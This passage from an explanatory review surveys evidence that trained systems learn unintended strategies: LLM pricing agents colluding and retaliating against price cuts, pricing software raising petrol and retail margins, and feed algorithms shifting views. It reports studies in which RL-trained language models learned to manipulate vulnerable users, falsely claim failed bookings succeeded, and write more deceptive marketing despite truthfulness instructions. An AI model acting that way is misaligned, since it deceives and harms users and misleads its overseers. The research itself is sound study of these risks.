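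By contrast, GPT-5.2 matched a 10 per cent price cut in full, with a response of 1.01, when given the profit prompt and memory files from Fish and colleagues' study. A seller maximising its current profit would have had a response of 0.37, and GPT-5.2 did not match the cut when its instructions covered only the current period. This is the best evidence from a prompted model for the strategy claim, because the prompt mentioned only profit and the experiment included no training. Fish and colleagues note that models may pick up ideas about collusion from published economics papers and antitrust cases, but nobody can yet trace the behaviour to particular texts.

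The evidence is still limited. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, not significantly above it. The same model averaged about 1.22 times the competitive profit in Fish and colleagues' longer runs, a fairly similar result. Tran and Yu could not tell whether the response came from the model itself or from its memory files. OpenAI's service does not reliably reproduce a model's random choices, which made the paired tests noisier.

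The agents' writing did not reliably indicate how they would behave. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and the other models in up to 16 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other one message per period, about four-fifths of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the traders did not respond to deviations, so an investigator who read the messages might suspect a cartel that nobody was enforcing.

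### What training against different rivals produces

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning. Their main model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Before this training, it charged far more than the monopoly price, earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival. They rewarded it for its own discounted profit over episodes of 16 periods and varied only the rival it faced.

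One rival was a copy of the model. Another played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model had charged in the previous period. The third, a cheater, normally charged the monopoly price but, from period three on, cut its price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the periods. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself and forced a 10 per cent price cut.

| Rival in training | Price when two copies meet | Response to the cut | Effect of the cut on the firm that made it |
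|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50, about the competitive price | None | Small loss, because the price was already competitive |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00, just above the monopoly price | None | Gain in all three runs |
| The cheater | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | Matched in full | In those seven runs, a loss in four and a gain in three |

The models trained against tit-for-tat and those trained against the cheater charged the same price and earned nearly the same profits, so an investigator looking only at outcomes could not tell them apart. The models trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep their own price high as a fixed rule. They did not learn to respond to a rival's price cut, because tit-for-tat never cut first, so two copies could have undercut each other without retaliation.

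Tran and Yu instructed the model to maximise profit and did not reward a contingent strategy as such, but training against the cheater produced one. Matching the cheater's price was profitable because the cheater usually returned to the monopoly price in the next period, whether or not the model had matched it. Matching won back customers but did not deter further cheating. When two copies of the model competed, however, each responded to the other's cuts in the same way, and in four runs this was enough to make a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. This enforcement of high prices was a by-product of training the model to exploit a cheater.

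That enforcement was fragile. A firm that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains 0.395 of one period's competitive profit, then loses 0.434 in the next period, when its rival matches the cut. If the two copies then take turns making the cut, the first cut is unprofitable only with a discount factor above about 0.91. Cuts of 5 per cent or less were usually profitable even when the rival matched them, because the two copies were charging slightly more than the monopoly price. Two of the four losses were very small. In the two runs where a high price did not hold, the copies undercut each other until their prices fell to cost or below.

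A price war against the cheater would have earned the model about 5 per cent more over an episode than matching. If the model answered a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's price, the cheater stopped cheating for ten periods. None of the nine runs learned to do this. The training method compares sessions in groups of eight and makes an answer more likely if it did better than the group's average, so it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Each run tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating.

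Q-learning programs, which try every price at random, learned to wage the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience as the language model. With a similar amount, they learned it in only one of 50 runs. Tran and Yu also inserted price wars into the language model's training, in place of one in ten of its responses to a cheat, and it then learned to use them in all four runs. In three of those runs, it used them mainly in situations like those in its training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session, and its copies did not wage war over a 10 per cent cut from the price where they settled.

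Irrelevant changes also easily disrupted the trained models' pricing. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, 12 of the 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B models they tested charged exactly that price in at least 90 per cent of periods. A tenfold change of currency stopped two of the seven high-priced pairs from the cheater experiment from keeping their prices high. Both results are evidence against the agent claim.

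The trained models were small, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trained for at most a few hundred rounds. Larger models or longer training might produce strategies that these runs did not, although untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often. The counts are also too low to give a reliable rate, since four runs out of nine is consistent with a true share from 14 to 79 per cent. Among other model sizes and another model family, three of nine pairs enforced high prices.

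Tran and Yu tested only deviations lasting one period, so they could have missed a strategy that punishes persistent undercutting. They also did not test leading models from companies other than OpenAI. They warn against reading their results as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe.

### When the reward is human approval

User ratings, like profit, can lead a language model to an unwanted strategy. Companies train models on these ratings, and a model can raise them by being useful or by telling people what they want to hear. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to ChatGPT.

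In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small language models on approval from users simulated by another language model. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour when a user seemed to want approval for it, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

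In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss the problem. The researchers had trained the model to win approval, but had neither instructed it to look for vulnerable people nor rewarded it separately for finding them. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also adapted its manipulation to the individual user.

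The main objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerable users to approve of harmful replies, so manipulation was bound to be rewarded. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit such approval even when it is rare, but not how often real users give it. Adding ordinary safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

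Batu El and James Zou added competition in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and trained the models on the choices of simulated audiences. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

| Audience | Gain from training | Change in what the models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
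| Voters | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative changes, so the near-tripling of disinformation could have started from a low level. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers can return a product or stop trusting a seller. If an audience judges a message only by its appeal, training does not favour a true claim over an equally attractive false one, and an instruction to be truthful competes with the reward.

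The increase in deception supports the outcome claim, but it may not reflect a contingent strategy, because a model that has learned to exaggerate will do so whatever its competitors write. Williams and colleagues' models came closer to a contingent strategy, since they changed their behaviour according to the user. However, neither experiment made a competitor or user change their behaviour and measured how the model responded.

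## Field studies of pricing software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices to apps and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel. The records also let pricing software detect a competitor's price cut within minutes. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened when such software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

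### Finding the stations that used software

No public list shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from changes in each station's behaviour (Clark and Ershov, 2023). For each station, they found the week of the most abrupt change in each of four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of its response to competitors, and its reactions to the price of crude oil and to local weather. If the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

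A simple comparison of adopters with other stations would be misleading, because stations choose whether and when to adopt. In a January 2021 draft, adopters were in denser areas and faced more competitors even before they adopted. If managers buy software when competition is getting fiercer, falling margins could hide any increase in margins from the software. The simple comparison in that draft showed almost no effect.

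The economists therefore needed an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but does not affect its margins in any other way. They used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted it, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology or train staff to use it for reasons that have little to do with competition in one town. The estimates could still be wrong if a brand changed its general pricing policy when it introduced the software, because they would then include the effects of both changes. In the 2021 draft, an alternative instrument based on local broadband gave similar but somewhat larger estimates, which makes this problem less likely.

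### What happened to margins

A station's margin here is its price minus tax and the wholesale cost of fuel. The effect of adopting pricing software depended on which other stations had adopted it.

| Stations | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | Up roughly 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, where only some adopted | No increase |
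| Markets with two or three stations, where all adopted | Up almost 40% |

Assad and colleagues conclude that adopting the software changed how stations compete, because it did not help stations without competitors. If it had only predicted demand or tracked wholesale costs better, it should have helped those stations too.

The increase is large relative to the margin but small relative to the pump price. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets rose by 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents per litre, and prices rose by 4 cents, or about 3 per cent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats estimates of 9 and 28 per cent from an even earlier draft, from 2020, and treats them as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude.

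Station owners presumably buy pricing software to earn more, so higher margins alone do not establish even the outcome claim. Clark and Ershov note that the estimates are in line with the profit gains software developers claim. Owners may not have intended the weaker competition, however.

### Did the software learn to collude?

The evidence for learning comes mainly from timing. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets rose by 0.6 cents per litre in the first six months after both stations adopted the software, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They were 1.2 cents higher in the next six months and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Assad and colleagues compare this delay with Calvano and colleagues' simulated programs, which also took a long time to reach high prices.

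The estimates are less precise than this sequence suggests. Roughly 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters, and the data ended in December 2018, about a year and a half after most stations adopted. The 95 per cent ranges are about 0 to 2.4 cents for the second half-year and 0.4 to 7.4 cents after that. Because they overlap, the data are consistent with either a sharp rise after a year or a much more gradual one.

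The petrol stations are also only loosely comparable to the simulations. After a break in the number of price changes, the average station changed its price nine times a day, or about 3,300 times a year. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed at least 400,000 periods to learn. If the petrol software learned to punish price cuts, it must have learned much more efficiently, trained on older data or combined the experience of many stations. Human cartels can also be slow. Assad and colleagues cite vitamin producers who took several years to raise their prices.

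They also found that when both stations had adopted the software, the probability that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but the stations did not become quicker to follow increases. The station that usually charged more had undercut its rival on about one day in ten before adoption, but almost never did afterwards. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs learned from each other that undercutting was unprofitable.

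This resembles the punishment in simulations, but it is not a deviation test because nobody forced a station to cut its price. The researchers also identified adopters partly by how fast they responded to competitors, so adopters would tend to respond faster by definition. That would not explain the more telling result, that adopters followed only price cuts.

Several explanations other than learned punishment remain:

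- A programmer could have written a rule that matches price cuts. Such a rule should work from the first day, which fits the delay poorly, but managers might have started cautiously and given the software more control as they came to trust it.
- The programs could have failed to learn to compete. Assad and colleagues reply that margins would then have started high and fallen. This answers the simplest version of the explanation, but programs whose experiments become correlated could also take months to reach high prices.
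- Competing stations could have used the same supplier. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A common supplier could coordinate its customers' prices deliberately, or by applying the same model to all of them.

Clark and Ershov acknowledge that researchers cannot observe which algorithm each competitor adopted, and they recommend that authorities take a census of the software. The study is good evidence that pricing software weakened competition between petrol stations, but only suggestive evidence that the software learned to do so.

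### Rules that raise prices in cycles

Amazon often lists several merchants' offers for the same product on one page. Most purchases go to the merchant in a featured position called the Buy Box, which Amazon usually gives to one of the cheapest. A merchant can therefore gain most of the sales by charging a cent less than everyone else, and many hire a repricing company to do this automatically. The merchant typically chooses how far to undercut, a minimum price, and what happens when the price reaches that minimum. An undercutting rule keeps the price there, while a resetting rule raises it to a chosen maximum and starts undercutting again.

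In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that adopting repricing tools led merchants to cut their own prices by 16.93 per cent and lowered market prices by 9.67 per cent. But in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent after a merchant adopted a resetting rule.

Suppose two merchants have undercut each other down to 10 dollars, and one resets its price to 15. If the other merchant's program is set to undercut the cheapest rival by a cent, it immediately charges 14.99. Nobody at the second firm has agreed to raise the price, and its program has no strategy for raising it. The two then undercut each other down to 10 again, but customers pay more on average than they would if both prices had stayed at 10. Real cycles can be much smaller. The price of one running shoe, sold by Amazon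 and one other merchant, rose and fell by 10 cents about every hour and forty minutes, and the merchant's profit margin at the average price was 35 per cent.

Musolff's model implies that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that cycling could spread considerably if the available rules stay the same. But cycling was still relatively rare in his data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

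The repricing companies developed resetting rules to escape price wars. A resetting rule is therefore a contingent strategy that people intended, so it does not support the strategy claim. However, when a merchant's undercutting rule follows a competitor's price upwards, the merchant may well not have intended the higher price.

### How a faster program raises prices

Pricing software can raise competitors' prices even when it isn't designed to. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. The daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

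The two shops from the earlier example show how the speed of price changes can matter. Each shop's unit sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Suppose one shop changes its price weekly, while the other uses a program that responds within the hour with its most profitable price, which is 3 plus a quarter of the slow shop's current price.

If the slow shop raises its price by 1, the fast shop raises its own by 0.25, which sends some customers back. The slow shop therefore loses only 1.75 sales instead of 2, which makes a higher price more attractive.

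| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both shops, setting prices independently | 4.00 | 32.00 |
| Slow shop | 4.29 | 32.14 |
| Fast shop | 4.07 | 33.15 |

Both prices rise, and the fast shop charges less than the slow one and earns more, as in Brown and MacKay's model. The fast program only has to respond reliably enough that the slow shop takes the response into account. It doesn't learn, punish or sacrifice any profit. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) concludes that a single firm with a better algorithm can harm consumers, so regulators who look only for collusion will miss part of the problem.

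Prices can rise further if both shops commit to rules. Suppose each program charges 2.40 plus half its rival's price. Both then charge 4.80 and earn 34.56. Neither shop could earn more by changing its rule alone. For example, if one switched to a fixed price of 4, the other program would charge 4.40, and the shop that switched would earn only 33.60. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear rules like these can support even the monopoly price in some markets, although the rules would not be an obvious sign of collusion. Badly chosen rules can push prices up without limit, as happened with two booksellers on Amazon in 2011.

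Brown and MacKay estimated, rather than measured, how much speed raised the price of medicines. They fitted a model of the market to the data and calculated what would happen if all five retailers set prices at the same time. In a 2021 version of the study, they estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent. The observed gaps of 10 and 30 per cent could also have other causes, such as customers' loyalty to particular shops.

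Assad and colleagues tested this explanation on German petrol stations. If differences in speed were responsible, a station without software should have raised its margin after its rival adopted it, but they found no significant change. This result does not rule out the case in which both stations commit to pricing rules. Brown and MacKay say that either this or collusion could explain why margins rose only when both stations had adopted software.

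### Cases where people designed the effect

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 US lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023. The plaintiffs claimed that landlords used the software to coordinate on higher rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data about their rents and leases, which it used to recommend prices to their competitors. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

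In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no liability. If a court approves it, RealPage could no longer use competitors' confidential data to produce current recommendations and could train its models only on data at least a year old. The settlement would not establish whether the alleged coordination took place.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings whose managers used pricing software with others in the same cities. The software made rents rise more when demand was strong and fall more when it was weak. They then tested whether landlords with the same software set rents as if they cared only about their own profits or also about one another's. The data fitted coordination better, and they estimated that coordination added about 25 dollars a month to the average rent. Unlike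 the comparison of rents, this estimate depends on their model of how tenants choose between buildings.

In a complaint filed in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had used an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products for which other online shops would follow a price increase. According to the complaint, the program raised those prices and kept them high when the others followed, which earned Amazon more than a billion dollars. Amazon says the program was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the program years ago. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2024, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

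If the allegations are true, Nessie worked much like a resetting rule, and other shops' price-matching software raised prices in response. But its designers intended that effect. The more clearly company documents show that people planned to raise competitors' prices, the weaker the case is as evidence for unintended strategies.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

In most jurisdictions, competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices but lets each of them charge a high price independently. Clark and Ershov give two reasons why the law focuses on communication. Courts find it hard to tell whether collusion caused a high price, and the rule people follow when they coordinate is in their heads. It would also be hard in practice to ban shops from watching their competitors' public prices and responding to them, because competition requires them to do this. A court would have to say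 which responses were allowed.

Pricing software creates two legal problems. If competitors get their software from the same supplier, the supplier may act as the hub of a cartel, with its customers as the spokes. Existing law can deal with this if the customers have agreed to coordinate. If separate programs learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement, and in most places a firm does not break the law just by adopting such a program.

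Even a common supplier is not enough to prove an agreement. Clark and Ershov cite a 2023 class action against Las Vegas hotel operators that used the same revenue-management software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. By then, the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court held that licensing the same software did not itself restrain trade.

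Some US states have since changed their rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. Plaintiffs can also bring a case more easily, because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent conduct. New York passed a narrower law in October 2025 against landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

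Jamie Court, president of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, argues that petrol station owners, who are not allowed to agree on a price, should not be able to use an algorithm to set one for them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the state's wording was too broad, and its lawyer said that firms using pricing algorithms are not necessarily inflating prices. However, the California law may be too narrow to cover the cases that matter for the hypothesis. Two firms that train separate programs on public prices do not share an algorithm, so the law's new provisions would probably not apply even if both programs learned to punish price cuts.

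Clark and Ershov discuss proposals that would cover this case. Economists including Harrington and Calvano have suggested that authorities prohibit particular pricing rules, even if nobody agreed to use them. An authority could test a program in simulated markets before a firm deployed it, and flag it if it punished price cuts. Clark and Ershov argue that this is easier than regulating people because the rule is in the code. That holds for a rule written by hand, but with a trained neural network the authority would have to rely on the simulated tests.

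In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap for language-model agents. They point out that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. They suggest where policymakers might need to fill such gaps, but they do not recommend particular laws or claim that their framework covers narrower reinforcement-learning systems.

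Governments can also regulate how prices move, whether people or software set them. Germany introduced new rules for petrol stations on 1 April 2026, and according to the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics, a single midday increase replaced the previous seven to eight daily price spikes. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre around that date, while diesel margins did not change significantly. The effect on petrol weakened over time. The study compares only the two weeks before the reform with the two weeks after it, so other changes at the time could have contributed. Still, the early results suggest that making prices more predictable for drivers will not necessarily make fuel cheaper.

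### Prices without the code

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) say a key reason economists had so little evidence from real markets was that information about firms' pricing technology is scarce. Brown and MacKay could see how often each retailer changed its prices, but not the rules behind the changes. Musolff had a clearer view because Amazon merchants choose from a short menu of rules. Lawsuits can also force companies to produce internal documents. The menu and the documents mainly reveal strategies that people wrote. For software that may have learned its own strategy, economists still have little more than price records. If a station follows every price cut within five minutes, its price record looks the same whether a programmer wrote that rule or the software learned it.

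## Field studies of recommendation and advertising systems

In a 2021 forum post, Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff) asked whether there was evidence that recommenders change what people want rather than find what they already want. He was responding to Russell's claim that click-maximising algorithms make their users more predictable. One of his examples shows why the two are hard to tell apart. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel they had never heard of, they become more likely to click on its later videos, which serves the recommender's goal of maximising clicks. But the viewer may have learned only that the channel exists, and might have liked it just as much a year earlier.

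Suppose people on a platform start watching more extreme videos. A study has to separate four possible causes:

1. User choice: people search for the videos, subscribe to the channels or follow links from elsewhere.
2. Supply: creators publish more of them.
3. Ranking: the system places them higher than some other ordering would.
4. Change in the user: people who have seen such videos come to want or believe something different.

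Counting clicks on recommendations cannot separate these causes. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The click counts towards the 10 to 30 per cent of site activity that earlier studies credited to recommenders, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway.

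### Audits of YouTube

In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans who in 2020 installed a browser extension that recorded what they watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them. About 15 per cent watched at least one video from channels the researchers classed as "alternative", and 6 per cent watched at least one from an extremist channel. Most of the viewing time on these channels came from a small group of people, who tended to have expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

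These results point to user choice, but a record of what people watched doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to make that comparison. In each run, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random sidebar video, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

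The researchers used 125 histories from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

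This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing its most partisan viewers further in 2021 and 2022. However, Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat a person's viewing history as an expression of that person's preferences. If YouTube's earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, they would count that taste as the user's own. The histories also date from after YouTube substantially changed its recommender in 2019, so the results cannot settle what happened before the change.

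Measuring whether recommendations change opinions requires human participants rather than automated accounts. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports three experiments, one about gun policy and two about the minimum wage, in which people received either slanted or balanced recommendations. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on their attitudes, but the experiments were too short to show what months of such recommendations would do.

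### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

A chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows, is a convenient baseline for studying an algorithmic one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They showed each user the tweets in random order and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

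The algorithm selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores normally vary). Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD, and users felt worse about the other side after reading them. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. The algorithm was therefore not simply giving users the political tweets they said they wanted, even though Twitter's own tests had found that it kept them on the site longer.

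Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and partisan hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Some of the hostility in political feeds therefore reflects what people want even on reflection.

The study separates ranking from user choice better than most. But it recorded reactions to individual tweets, and a reader who feels worse about a political party after one tweet may not still feel that way hours later. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm may have introduced users to some of the accounts they follow.

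### Changing people's feeds at random

Researchers can test for a lasting change in users by altering the feeds of randomly chosen participants and surveying all participants later. Academics and Meta ran several such experiments together around the 2020 US election, and Meta could not block publication of the results. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users received chronological feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes another, which reduced the share of content that came from friends, groups and pages with the user's own political leaning.

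Two later experiments took place on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and a browser extension to move those posts up or down in the feed.

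| Experiment | Participants, including the comparison group | Change to the feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months in 2020 | Chronological order | No significant change in attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months in 2020 | About a third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
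| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 X users, 7 weeks in 2023 | Algorithmic instead of chronological | Views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 X users, 7 weeks in 2023 | Chronological instead of algorithmic | No significant change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 X users, 1 week in 2024 | 91% less exposure | 2.11 points warmer towards the other party |
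| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 X users, 1 week in 2024 | 23% more exposure | 2.48 points colder towards the other party |

The last two results are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are not very precise. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the study, gives 95 per cent ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the increase in warmth and 0.17 to 4.79 for the decrease. Its averages imply that participants saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day in one experiment and 4 more in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. Either each added post had a larger effect than each removed one, or the estimates are too rough to show the difference.

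### Why the results differ

The experiments changed feeds in different ways. Facebook's chronological feed affected several kinds of content at once. It reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these effects may have offset one another. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to cause hostility. Facebook users also saw much less political content to begin with. It made up about 7 per cent of the median user's feed in 2020, whereas Gauthier and colleagues classed about half of the posts in their participants' feeds as political, although the studies defined political content differently.

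Results also depend on whether the experiment turns an algorithm on or off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these views, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

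Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to accounts that they then followed. Participants who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative political activists. If they had returned to a chronological feed at the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it helped them find. The experiments at Meta could therefore have found no effect even if the algorithms had already influenced their users. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment also reacted differently for other reasons.

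The findings differ less when one compares the same outcome. In the experiment with X's own algorithm, hostility between supporters of the two parties did not change significantly, as in the Meta experiments. Hostility changed only when researchers selected posts for their hostility. Views about current events may be easier to shift than feelings about a party, and the election experiments did not measure views about the same events.

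Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that Americans' hostility towards the opposing party grew by about 1.1 SD over four decades, or a little under 0.03 SD a year. The chronological-feed experiment could detect an average effect of about that size, so it could have missed a smaller one that would add up over a decade. The comparison group was also unusual. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook's emergency measures against misinformation around the election changed the algorithmic feed while the experiment was running.

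These experiments partly answer Freitas-Groff's question. A real feed algorithm can change which accounts people follow and some of what they believe, at least on X in 2023. It is less clear whether their underlying preferences changed, because people may have discovered accounts they would always have liked, and they may have changed their views because of new information.

The evidence for Russell's explanation is much weaker. His argument requires that users click more after recommendations change them, and that training favours those recommendations because of the extra clicks. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and the hostile posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts. The algorithm in the other X experiment did increase engagement, but the posts it selected already had nearly five times as many likes, so it could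 have increased engagement without changing users. No field study has compared the deployed algorithm with one trained in a setting where recommendations don't change users, the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define user tampering.

Users' responses also cannot show what X's managers intended. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects can depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

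### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Internal documents can show what an operator wanted and when it learned of a problem. The best-known example concerns Facebook's decision, announced in January 2018, to have its News Feed favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as better for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

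Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, used documents from the former employee Frances Haugen to report that Facebook also had a commercial motive for its new ranking formula, because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. The formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, and adjusted the scores for how close the people were to each other. A post that started an argument could therefore easily outscore one that people read and enjoyed.

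Company researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had changed what they published. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. The party has reasons to blame Facebook for its tone, but its estimate describes a change in what it posted. The feed experiments could not measure such changes, because altering the feeds of a few thousand people does not change what politicians post for everyone else.

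Staff proposed several remedies, including removing the extra weight that the system gave to posts it predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health content in spring 2020. According to an internal note from that April, Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply the change more broadly if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, the same objective that the change was meant to correct.

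Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking counted an angry reaction as worth five likes, the same as the other emoji reactions. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

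Facebook replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. One of the 2020 election experiments gives this reply some support, since removing reshared posts from people's feeds had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. The experiment does not bear on the political parties' complaint about what they had to publish to reach anyone.

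### When an unintended effect becomes a tolerated one

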